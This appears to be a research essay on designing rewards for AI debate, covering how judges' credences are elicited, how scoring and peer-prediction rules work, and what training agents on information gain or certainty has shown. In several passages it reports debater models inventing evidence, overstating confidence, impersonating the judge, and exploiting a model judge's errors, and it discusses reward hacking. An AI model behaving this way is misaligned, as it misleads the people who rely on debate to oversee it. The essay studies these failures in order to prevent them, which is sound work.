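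Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, argue that how strongly someone is for something can change while their certainty stays the same. People who become depressed may be less strongly for everything without being less certain that charity is right. If a demon threatened your family, you might become strongly for praising something you thought wrong. Bykvist and Olson also doubt that being for something has a natural maximum strength to match a credence of 1. Sepielli sets the maximum at being for either blaming or not blaming an action, one of which is bound to happen. Bykvist and Olson find it absurd that someone should be more strongly for this than for blaming the action.

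These objections matter for a reward because debaters could earn it when only the judge's mood had changed. If a judge became listless during the debate and their support for the fish principle sank from 0.8 to 0.6, the verdict would fall from 0.40 to 0.30 and its entropy by 0.09 bits. The multiplication itself is also open to objection, because Bykvist and Olson question whether anyone could compare the strength of such an attitude with the strength of a factual belief, even if both ran from 0 to 1.

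Another expressivist reply, which Ridge discusses in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, is that worrying about being wrong is worrying about whether your judgments could be improved, by your own standards. On that account, moral uncertainty is close to uncertainty about the outcome of reflection, which would favour measuring the judge's considered view. But people who have never thought about how their judgments might improve can still be unsure what is right. Expressivists can also define credence by the odds at which someone would act on a judgment, and say that this works the same way for moral and factual judgments.

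Few people in this dispute deny that moral certainty comes in degrees. In *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note that even expressivists want to allow that we can be less sure of a moral claim than of a factual one. Schwarz treats moral uncertainty as a reason to abandon non-cognitivism. So the dispute does not rule out measuring moral credences, but it makes the factual premise the safer choice, because both camps agree on what it means to have a credence that fish feel pain.

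The judge may also be uncertain about metaethics. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* argues that people who are morally uncertain cannot also be confident moral realists, and should take seriously the view that there are no objective moral facts. A judge at 0.5 on whether eating fish is wrong might therefore be unsure which answer is right, or unsure whether there is a single right answer. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but evidence about fish would help only with the first kind of uncertainty.

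### Whether the judge should become more certain

If informed and reasonable people disagree about how much animal pain matters, a judge who ends the debate undecided may have understood the question best. Even in Rawls's ideal of wide reflective equilibrium, a "plurality of conceptions" may remain after people have considered every reasonable argument. Rewarding debaters for reducing the judge's uncertainty about the moral principle would push the judge to choose one conception anyway.

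One response is to let the judge give a range instead of a single number, such as a credence in the principle between 0.2 and 0.8. Vallinder thinks that people may often be unable to say which of two moral claims is more likely, which would make ranges more suitable for moral questions than for factual ones. But the entropy would then be a range too, from 0.72 to 1 bit in this example. Vallinder also shows that a person who starts with a wide enough range may keep it however much evidence arrives, and argues that this problem is hard to avoid. A debater rewarded for narrowing such a range might therefore never earn a reward.

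There is also a case for rewarding debaters who reduce the judge's moral uncertainty. The judge has to decide what to eat, and much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes or faulty reasoning that a debate could correct. A judge who remains uncertain may not have listened carefully, and a reward designed to preserve all moral uncertainty would also preserve uncertainty that comes from confusion.

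Designers could instead measure the judge's uncertainty about the disagreement itself. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that nearly all moral philosophers who accept that fish feel pain think eating them is wrong. A debater who showed that these philosophers are divided would improve the judge's log score on that claim by 3.32 bits, and a survey could confirm the gain. The judge's credence in the verdict might then fall from 0.72 to 0.5. If the reward depended on the verdict's entropy, this would lower the debater's reward by 0.14 bits.

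## How to elicit the belief from human judges

Whichever belief the designers choose to measure, they see only what the judge reports. A debater's reward therefore depends on when the designers ask the judge, what form the answer takes and whether the judge has a reason to answer honestly.

### The New York University debates

The most detailed precedent is *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, in which Julian Michael and colleagues ran debates between people. Two debaters who had read a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted.

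1. The judge reads the question and states a credence in each answer before anyone has argued.
2. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and states new credences, which the debaters can see.
4. The judge either ends the debate, which makes those credences final, or accepts a small penalty for another round.

The judge's score is

log₂(final credence in the correct answer) − 0.05t

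where t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and finishes at 0.9 scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. The screen showed judges both possible scores as they set their credences. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, but a leaderboard ranked them by their averages.

The penalty should make judges stop when they would learn too little from another round. A rational judge cannot expect to become more confident in a particular answer, so the value of another round depends on how far their credence might move in either direction. At 0.9, another round is just worth the penalty if it is equally likely to move the judge to 0.975 or 0.825. At 0.5, it has to be able to move the judge to about 0.63 or 0.37. Michael and colleagues instead reasoned that a judge at 0.9 should continue even if their confidence would rise by only two points.

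Expected information gain determined when the judge stopped. Each debater's reward was instead the logarithm of the judge's final credence in their own answer, which is a form of reward for winning. The reward did not penalize length, because a penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

| Format | Information per round (bits) | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
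| Debate between people | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| One human consultant | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Judges learned enough per round to outweigh the penalty only in the debates between people. In the other three formats, they would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and stopping, which scores −1. But judges stopped some of the debates between people too early. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, and in another 8% they stopped as soon as they had changed their minds. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped early partly to avoid the effort of another round, which the score did not count.

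To reward each contribution, designers would have to change this procedure in two ways. The judge reads both debaters' speeches together, so the change in credence measures their joint effect. Rewarding the debaters separately would require the judge to report a credence between speeches. Judges are also scored only on their final credences. Michael and colleagues argue that judges have no reason to misreport earlier credences, but judges aren't directly rewarded for reporting them accurately either. A judge might pretend to doubt a debater to draw out more evidence. Scoring the credence from one randomly chosen turn, and hiding the credences from the debaters, would reduce this problem.

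### Sliders, odds and bets

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* asked judges to pick an answer and rate their confidence from 0, "not at all confident", to 100. Judges can answer this question easily, but their ratings are hard to convert into credences. A judge with no idea which of two answers is right might choose 0 or 50, and a rating of 30, read as a probability, would mean that the judge favours the answer they didn't pick. A slider with one answer at each end avoids this ambiguity.

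A slider with one-point steps cannot distinguish 99% from 99.9%, but odds of 99 to 1 and 999 to 1 can. Under the log score, a judge who is wrong loses 6.6 bits at 99% and 10 bits at 99.9%. Rounding also distorts the reward in the middle of the scale. If a judge rounds to the nearest 10%, an argument that moves them from 0.84 to 0.86 appears to move them from 0.8 to 0.9, so the measured entropy drop is 0.25 bits instead of 0.05. The debater earns nothing for moving the same judge from 0.76 to 0.84, because both round to 0.8.

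Designers can also infer a judge's credence from choices between bets. The judge chooses between winning a prize if the manufacturer knew of the defect and winning the same prize with a stated chance. A judge who prefers the first bet when the stated chance is 60%, but the second when it is 70%, has a credence between 60% and 70%. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two versions of this method that Karni proposed, neither of which requires people to be indifferent to risk.

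None of these forms records how firmly the judge holds a credence. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed people a grid of black and white squares for a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen square was white, then updated the estimate using a test that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those who had looked for longer changed their estimates less, although under Bayes' rule only the average estimate should matter. Two judges who both report 0.5 could therefore give a debater different rewards for the same argument. Asking for a range as well as a number would help designers spot this, even if they calculated the reward from the number alone.

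### Hedging and confusing payments

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting gives the best average score, but a judge who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% to avoid a large loss. Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to remove this motive. Under this rule, the score determines the judge's chance of winning a fixed prize, so a judge who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly.

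Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their true beliefs when the payment rule rewards doing so. They told participants the exact chance that a hidden urn was red rather than blue, then asked them to report it on a slider. Reporting a chance q of red gave a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. Participants knew the right number, so any other report was an error.

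| What participants saw | False reports, all cases | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only a statement that accurate reports maximise the chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the payment rule made people report less honestly. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% but reports 70% raises their chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if it is red. This can look like worthwhile protection against blue, and it lowers their overall chance of winning by just one percentage point. One participant explained that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever color the urn was. When the true chance was not 50%, less than a quarter of the wrong reports were within five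 percentage points of the true chance, so most were not slips in entering the number.

Hedging like this would shrink a debater's reward. If a judge moves from 0.5 to 0.8 but reports 0.7, the measured entropy drop is 0.12 bits instead of 0.28. Hedging can also hide real differences between people. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women when participants couldn't see the payment details, but the difference disappeared when they could.

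The problem affects more than one rule. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports in a method based on bets. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) concludes from a review of such experiments that the most popular methods discourage honest reporting. Designers should probably use a proper score, tell judges that honest reporting is in their interest, and give the formula only to those who ask. In the 2022 experiment, one participant in 60 asked for it.

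That advice is a reason not to show judges their possible scores, as the New York University debates did. Judges in those debates were underconfident below 90%, as we would expect if they were hedging, but overconfident above it. They were experienced and used a different score, so we cannot attribute either pattern to the display.

### Whether asking changes the answer

Rewarding debaters for every turn requires asking the same judge for their belief many times. In Danz and colleagues' experiment, repetition alone did not affect the rate of false reports, which showed no trend over ten rounds when participants could see the incentives from the start. When participants learned about the incentives only through feedback after each round, experience with the payment raised the rate from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

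However, those participants were reporting a chance they had been told, so asking could not change it. A debate judge who has written down 0.8 might defend that number or feel obliged to change it after every speech. Designers could test this by asking a random half of the judges only at the end and comparing the two groups' final credences. As a related precaution, one version of the October 2026 debate study had judges answer a different question on the same topic after the debate, so they could not repeat their first answer. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, which could be due to chance.

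### Random errors in the reports

Even honest judges will not always give the same number for the same belief. Akke and colleagues show how this distorts the comparison between belief movement and uncertainty reduction. If each report contains an independent error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² to the measured movement at every step, because each step compares two reports. On average, the errors don't change the measured reduction in uncertainty, because they bias the measured uncertainty by the same amount at the start and the end.

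Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Over ten turns, they add 0.2 to the movement, which is almost as much as the 0.25 by which uncertainty falls when a judge starts at 0.5 and becomes certain. Even a perfectly rational judge would therefore appear to overreact.

Akke and colleagues estimate the error in the reports from consecutive changes. A report that is too high makes one change too large and the next too small, so random errors tend to push consecutive changes in opposite directions. In their simulation of a rational agent, the correction reduced the average excess movement from 0.024 to about zero. The correction assumes that the errors are independent and average to zero, which cannot hold near credences of 0 or 1. A judge who overreacts to one speech and moves back after the next produces the same pattern, so the correction may also remove some real overreaction.

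Errors in the judge's reports add noise to the debaters' rewards. Suppose a judge's credence stays at 0.7 and each report has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured entropy drop then has a standard deviation of about 0.09 bits per turn, as large as the average information in a whole round of the human debates. These errors average out over many turns, and any undeserved gain for one debater is subtracted from the next debater's reward. Errors in the belief shift do not average out, because the belief shift cannot be negative. It would reward debaters with about 0.017 bits per turn even if they told the judge nothing, so they would have a reason to prolong the debate.

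Averaging reports from several judges reduces the noise. Averaging four reports with independent errors halves it, but requires paying for four times as many judgments.

### When nobody reveals the answer

The log score, the binarized rule and the bets all require someone to learn the answer eventually. If the question is whether eating fish is wrong, nobody can determine whether a judge who reported r should score log₂ r or log₂(1 − r). Averaging the two scores, weighted by the judge's own report, does not help because the result is −H(r), which is highest for a judge who claims to be certain. The substitutes for a known answer all compare the judge's report with other reports.

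One option is to score judges on how well they predict their own later credence. A rational judge whose credence is 0.7 expects it to be 0.7 on average next week, so 0.7 is the best report. But the judge makes both the prediction and the later report, so they can raise their score by misreporting both. In this example, honest reports earn −0.88 bits on average, while claiming certainty in the same answer both times earns zero, the maximum score.

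Judges could instead predict another judge's credence. Suppose two judges start at 0.5 and each reads a separate audit that is right 80% of the time. If the first judge's audit says that the manufacturer knew of the defect, their credence rises to 0.8. The other audit will agree with probability 0.68, so the second judge's credence will average 0.61. The first judge does best by reporting 0.61, even though their own credence is 0.8. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the second judge sees the first report, the first judge no longer has this reason to hedge, but now has a reason to mislead the second. Their market therefore relies on a later forecaster who has seen much more evidence.

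Peer prediction corrects for the hedging by scoring what each person's report implies about another person's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for people who rate products and services. Suppose a judge who finds an argument convincing should expect 70% of other judges to agree, while a judge who finds it unconvincing should expect 40% to find it convincing. Judges report only "convincing" or "unconvincing". The system converts each report into the matching prediction, 70% or 40%, and uses the log score to compare it with another judge's report. A convinced judge expects to score −0.88 bits for an honest report and −1.15 bits for a false one.

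This requires the designers to know the 70% and 40% figures, and the judges' reactions to be related to one another. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reward honest grading. It compared each grader with a statistic unrelated to what that grader had seen, so a constant report did at least as well as an honest one. Honesty is also only one equilibrium. If every judge always says "convincing", each earns −0.51 bits, which is better than honest judges can expect.

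Drazen Prelec's 2004 Bayesian truth serum does not require designers to know these figures. Each judge gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Judges earn the logarithm of the ratio of their answer's actual share to its average predicted share, so they gain if their answer is more common than predicted. Suppose 40% of judges say that eating fish is wrong, and everyone predicted 25%. Those judges earn log₂(0.40/0.25) = 0.68 bits, and the rest lose 0.32. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. The idea is that people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each judge should expect their own answer to be surprisingly common.

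According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the score rewards an honest respondent for how much its answer shifts a peer's belief on average. This closely resembles the belief-shift reward for debaters. The paper also notes that the truth serum can fail with only three respondents, and that anyone who predicts a share of 0 or 1 faces an unlimited loss. The truth serum is also harder to use for debate because it elicits answers instead of credences. Designers could use credence ranges as the answers, such as 60 to 80%, but would need a large panel to fill them.

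Language models can also take part in such schemes. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), models answer a question, and each gets a higher reward the more its answer helps other models predict the remaining answers. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, but it does not study debaters before a judge.

All these guarantees depend on how people value their scores. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that peer prediction usually assumes each extra point is worth the same. They find that without this assumption, no existing method naturally keeps people honest unless it makes other strong assumptions. A leaderboard violates the assumption, because a judge who cares only about first place may gamble on extreme reports.

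Evidence from people is not encouraging either. *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen) found no significant difference between answers given under the truth serum and answers given without any incentive, and so did not replicate an earlier positive result. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the few tests of methods that work without a known answer have had mixed results.

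### If the judges share a mistake

Suppose a forged memo convinces nearly every judge that the manufacturer knew of the defect, when it did not. The table compares a typical judge, whose credence that the manufacturer knew is 0.9, with a rare judge who recognises the forgery and whose credence is 0.1. For peer prediction, the table uses the figures from the earlier example and counts the typical judge as convinced and the rare one as unconvinced. For the truth serum, it assumes that 5% of judges recognise the forgery and that everyone predicted that 2% would.

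| What determines the score | Judge who is fooled (bits) | Judge who is not (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | −3.32 | −0.15 |
| The judge's own later view, if unchanged | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| The other judges' credences | −0.47 | −3.00 |
| Peer prediction | −0.51 | −1.32 |
| Truth serum, payment for the answer | −0.04 | +1.32 |

Scoring judges against one another penalises a judge who is right when the others are wrong. The truth serum can reward that judge, but only because the others underestimated how many judges would disagree with them. If they had predicted that 10% would disagree, the judge who was right would have lost a bit.

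The truth serum can also reward a minority for a wrong answer. A comment on *Surprising Popularity*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of people who believe homeopathy cures cancer. They know that they are a minority, but other people may not realise how many of them there are. If 10% of a panel believe in the cure and the panel predicted 3%, each believer earns 1.74 bits.

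The post acknowledges that the truth serum works on almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. Its main objection to the method is that people do best by joining the largest group that can coordinate on an answer, and reporting the truth is only one way to coordinate. Separating the judges and varying the questions would make it harder to coordinate in other ways. On a moral question, though, judges who report their beliefs honestly may still share a prejudice, and nobody can say with authority which column of the table a dissenter belongs in.

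### Models that predict the judge's credence

Training may require far more debates than people can judge. Michael and colleagues therefore propose training a model judge on human judgments and using it to train the debaters, while people continue to judge some new debates. The model could learn to predict correct answers, human credences or a mixture of the two. If nobody knows the correct answer, it can only learn from the human credences.

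Expected information gain requires such a model to predict the judge's response before the judge hears anything. The model has to predict the probability of each possible response, not just the average response. Suppose a judge's belief is 0.7 and is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.5. The average is still 0.7, so predicting only the average would show no gain, even though the judge's entropy will fall by 0.15 bits on average.

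In Chan and colleagues' experiment, whenever the grid had at least one white square, participants gave an updated estimate for each possible test result without knowing which one would occur. Debate judges could similarly say what they would believe if an audit cleared the manufacturer and what they would believe if it did not. Designers could then check the answers for consistency. For example, a judge who is at 0.5, considers both results equally likely, and would move to 0.9 or 0.3 has made a mistake, because the average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6.

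A model judge can be noisy too. Kenton and colleagues used an answer's share of eight votes as the reward. If the model votes for an answer 70% of the time and the votes are independent, that share has a standard deviation of 0.16. The model might also ignore the debate and rely on what it already knows, in which case debaters would learn little from its verdicts. Michael and colleagues hope that training the model on human judgments will help, but are not sure it will be enough.

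The more serious problem is that debaters can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. A phrase that raises the predicted credence without affecting any person would earn a reward every time. Kenton and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject solutions that rely on advanced results without proving them, because the debater might invent such results. But their solver still learned to impersonate the judge when it had no opponent, and instructions can only cover tricks that someone has anticipated.

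Using several model judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. In the October 2026 study, a weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 46% before a debate to 65% afterwards, but no method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges.

Designers could have people judge some debates and use their credences to set the reward in those debates, without telling the debaters which ones. If people judged one debate in 20, a trick that earned 0.5 bits from the model and nothing from people would still earn 0.475 bits on average. The human reports would be more useful for finding the model's errors and retraining it than for deterring such tricks, although the debaters would then search for new errors.

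## What training on information gain has shown

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on a judge's information gain. Most of the evidence comes from single AI agents with no opponent, so it applies to debate only indirectly.

### Debaters told to inform the judge

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, define a debater's reward as the mutual information between its message and the right answer, given everything the judge has already seen. They do not train debaters on this reward. Their experiments only prompt two models to supply missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims, while a program checks their quotations.

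The task was to decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained an error. The table gives the average over ten runs of F2, a score out of 100 that weights catching errors more heavily than avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Prompted to win | Prompted to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 83.5 |
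| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 79.8 |

Debaters prompted to inform did far better than debaters prompted to win, who often made up evidence or overstated their confidence. The informative debaters were only slightly better than one model working alone, and in one pairing they were worse. They also skipped the debate whenever both models agreed at the start. Letting the competitive debaters do the same improved their results, but they still did worse than the informative debaters in every pairing. The quotation checks may explain some of the remaining difference.

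Chen and colleagues also prove that informative debate is never worse for the judge than competitive debate. However, the proof compares the best equilibrium of the informative game with the worst equilibrium of the competitive one, where the judge learns nothing from the messages. They accept that competitive debate can do better than this worst case. Their payoff also doesn't require honesty. A debater who always states the opposite of the truth gives as much information as an honest one, as long as the judge knows that it does this.

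The closest thing to training on information gain is a critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for convincing a judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly; it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones, which they think is harder to learn than only finding fault. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) rewards messages between debating models for turning a wrong answer into a right one and penalises them for the reverse. But it trains only a filter that decides which messages to pass on, not the debaters.

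### Search agents rewarded at every turn

Researchers have trained single agents on information gain since 2025. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, trained agents to answer questions by searching the web for up to ten turns. After each turn before the last, the agent earns

p(correct answer, after the turn) − p(correct answer, before the turn)

where p is the probability that the agent itself gives to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's words so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The last turn earns a score for how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one.

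The aim was to fix a weakness in GRPO, a common training method that samples several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt at a hard question fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. A reward for each turn can still distinguish a search that came close to the answer from one that made no progress.

Two later methods use the logarithm of the probability, which makes the reward a change in log score. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained an agent that picks documents from a fixed collection, and measured the belief of a frozen reference model so that the standard would not shift during training. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sampled answers with and without the retrieved evidence and grouped those with the same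 meaning. Their reward is the rise in the log probability of the group containing the correct answer.

| Method | Whose belief | Model size | Rewarded for final answers only | With information gain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's own | 7 billion parameters | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's own | 3 billion | 32.3 | 47.6 |
| Dou | A frozen model's | 3 billion | 43.0 at best, then 0 | 51.8 |
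| Hu and colleagues | The agent's own | 3 billion | 29.9 | 34.6 |

All three methods use the correct answer during training. The first three rows show word overlap with the correct answer, and the last shows exact matches. Dou tested on one set of questions, and the other figures are averages over seven sets.

Information gain worked best when combined with the reward for final answers. On its own, it brought Wang and colleagues' larger model to 52.8 and the smaller one to 34.4, only slightly better than rewarding final answers alone. They conclude that the information reward is not open to reward hacking, because training on it alone did not collapse. That conclusion may not carry over to debate, because a debater writes everything it wants the judge to believe, while a search agent reads web pages it didn't write.

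Their use of the plain probability would matter in a debate too because, unlike the log score, it doesn't discourage overstatement. A debater who is 80% sure of a claim would expect a reward of 0.12 for moving the judge from 0.6 to 0.8, but 0.23 for moving the judge from 0.6 to 0.99.

The information reward in Dou's experiment may have helped more by keeping training stable than by rewarding information. At step 50, the agent with the information reward scored 42.9 and the agent without it scored 43.0. The second agent then began to break the required answer format. By step 150, all its attempts broke the format and earned the same penalty, so training stalled. Dou credits the information reward with keeping the scores within each group varied, but other rewards might also have done this. Each group contained only two attempts, so ties were likely. Even with the information reward, exact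 matches fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200.

Hu and colleagues considered rewarding the fall in entropy over all groups of answers. They instead based the reward on the correct group's probability, because the entropy version would also reward a model for becoming confident in a wrong answer. Their 34.6% is the best result from five weights on the information reward. The other four gave between 30.4% and 32.7%, with no clear trend, so part of the improvement may be luck.

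In one of their examples, the question is where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. One document identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and another says that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. Together, the documents raised the probability of the correct answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. A single agent collects the reward for both searches, but if two debaters each held one document, each would have a reason to wait for the other to speak first, according to Chen and Waggoner's theorem on complements.

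*InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts the reward further. Its agent reads a long text in pieces and keeps notes, and is rewarded for notes that make the correct answer more probable, but only in runs where it answered correctly. They argue that in failed runs the measure reflects other mistakes as well as the quality of the notes. On all four tests, their agent did better than one rewarded only for final answers, for example scoring 12.8% against 10.0% on questions about long conversations. In a separate check, which also relied on knowing the answer, the measure nearly always ranked a genuine passage above two altered copies in which the key facts were wrong. It did so much more reliably than measures of text similarity.

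*InfoPO* (2026) comes closer to rewarding a belief shift. It hides a reply an agent received and measures how much this changes the agent's next action. This part of the reward doesn't require a correct answer, but training combines it with a reward for completing the task. In a debate, a similar reward would go to any speech that changed what the judge did next, whether or not the change was an improvement.

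### Reward can rise while the agent learns to ask nothing

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (March 2026), Zou, Chen and colleagues described what can go wrong when agents that need to ask questions are rewarded only for their final answers. In one task, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis. Its reward rose during training, but its questions did not uncover more new facts, and it became only slightly better at using the replies.

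To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the questions and replies the same but had a fixed rule or a stronger model do the updating instead of the agent. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with high rewards. The agent's own updating had been so poor that good questions hardly improved its answers, so training did little to reinforce them. Because the agent got few informative replies, it didn't learn to update better either.

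In another test, every reply from the patient was replaced with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score from 41.3 to 30.5 before training, but only from 61.0 to 55.5 after training. The trained agent was also more likely to stick to its first judgment. Much of its improvement therefore came from guessing better from the opening description.

Zou and colleagues prove a version of this under a long list of assumptions. When an agent is poor at both asking questions and updating its beliefs, each training step can improve its questions only in proportion to how well it already updates, and its updating only in proportion to a weighted sum of the two skills. An agent that starts near zero on both therefore stays there for many steps.

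Their remedy labels each step as helpful or unhelpful and shifts credit towards the helpful ones. A question is helpful if the reply reveals something new, and an update is helpful if it raises the agent's confidence in the correct answer. The method beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. On a task that requires working out a person's preferences, the score rose from 18 to 80. When they flipped 10% of the labels at random, the score on that task was 40, but with 20% flipped it was 65, so individual runs seem to vary a lot.

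A judge who updates poorly would hide the value of good arguments in the same way. The debater earns 0.53 bits for the audit if the judge follows Bayes' rule, but only 0.007 bits if the judge's probability moves from 0.5 to 0.55. If the same judge moves to 0.6 whenever a debater sounds confident, the debater earns 0.03 bits for sounding confident, four times as much as for the audit, and so would learn to sound confident and leave the audit out.

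Debate training could make this harder to escape because designers often freeze the judge, so it can't learn to update better as Zou and colleagues' agents could. This may have held back Kenton and colleagues' critic. Designers could calculate the reward from a model that updates better than the judge. The debater would then have a reason to present the audit, but the real judge might still ignore it.

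### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

The closest test of rewarding certainty alone comes from training language models to be more certain of their own answers, without using correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reinforces high-confidence outputs and reports better reasoning. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and trains the model to lower the entropy across the groups. The entropy is 0.81 bits if six of eight answers fall in one group and two in another, and zero if all eight fall in the same group.

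The early gains can be large. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues trained 13,440 models and found that ten training steps on a single problem, without its answer, improved performance more than ordinary reinforcement learning on thousands of examples. A related method rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. According to *ETTRL* (2025), this raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on the AIME 2024 competition by 211%.

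Becoming more certain can make a model's answers more accurate without adding any knowledge. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on each of many yes/no questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If the model picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If training makes it more certain, it picks its top answer nearly every time and its accuracy rises to almost 70%. But its stated confidence becomes much less reliable, and by the time it gives its top answer a probability of 0.99, its average log score has fallen from −0.88 to −2.00 bits.

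This gain is unlikely to carry over to a judge, whose verdict is normally the answer they already think more likely. Raising the judge's credence in that answer from 0.7 to 0.99 does not change the verdict or its accuracy, but it still harms the log score.

Longer training can damage the answers as well. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an entropy reward produced the same character whatever the prompt after a few updates. Stronger models sometimes avoided this early collapse but were still prone to get worse later. The paper's own reward, based on a different measure of confidence, avoided the collapse. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, low entropy is an informative reward only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and tends to be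 more confident when it is right. Even then, rewarding it may eventually cause overconfidence and poorer reasoning. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), another survey, warns that rewarding poorly calibrated confidence can reinforce errors.

A frozen judge cannot collapse in this way, because training changes only the debaters. But the debaters could learn to write whatever makes the judge certain. That is useful only if the judge's confidence is a better guide to the truth than confidence was in the human studies.

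### A direct test

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different rewards and compare how well each copy informs the same judge. The questions need answers that the experimenters know and the judge cannot look up, as in the New York University debates about stories. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses a similar setup and has each debater argue both sides of every question in turn, in case one answer is easier to defend.

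In the table, a speech moves the judge's credence in one answer from q to p, and f is the judge's credence at the end of the debate.

| Reward | What the debater earns | Likely failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | The final credence in its side | Invented quotations and other tricks that win verdicts |
| Entropy drop | H(q) − H(p) | Conceding to a wrong opponent |
| Belief shift | D(p‖q) | Pushing the judge back and forth |
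| Hindsight payment | f log₂(p/q) + (1 − f) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) | A misleading last speech |

The judge's credences are enough to calculate all four rewards. The experimenters would use the correct answers only to evaluate the results, so the comparison would also be relevant to questions without an answer key. A fifth group, rewarded by the change in the judge's log score on the correct answer, would show how much performance the other groups lose by training without an answer key.

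The training could work as follows.

1. Choose questions on which the debaters, with the story in front of them, are more accurate than the judge, a condition that Elasky and colleagues' results support.
2. Freeze a model as the judge, and read its credence from the probabilities it gives to the two answers after every speech. The debaters never see these credences.
3. Play each debate up to a randomly chosen turn, sample several alternative speeches at that point, and play each one out to the end. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters this way.
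4. Calculate the reward for each alternative and reinforce the better ones, with the same word limits and the same amount of computation for every reward.

Step 3 matters because a rise in the judge's credence after a speech does not show how much the speech contributed to the outcome. Zhang (2026) warns against equating the two in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of ways to assign credit. Comparing alternative speeches from the same starting point measures the contribution directly. It also simplifies the entropy reward. Because H(q) is the same for every alternative, the debater learns to prefer whichever speech leaves the judge most certain.

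The debaters should be free to concede, because the entropy reward's most likely failure is unwarranted concessions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the October 2026 study of human judges, forbade debaters to abandon their assigned statement, a rule that would hide this failure. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because it was rewarded for winning. If the argument about concessions is right, debaters rewarded for the entropy drop should instead concede more often as training continues, even to opponents who are wrong.

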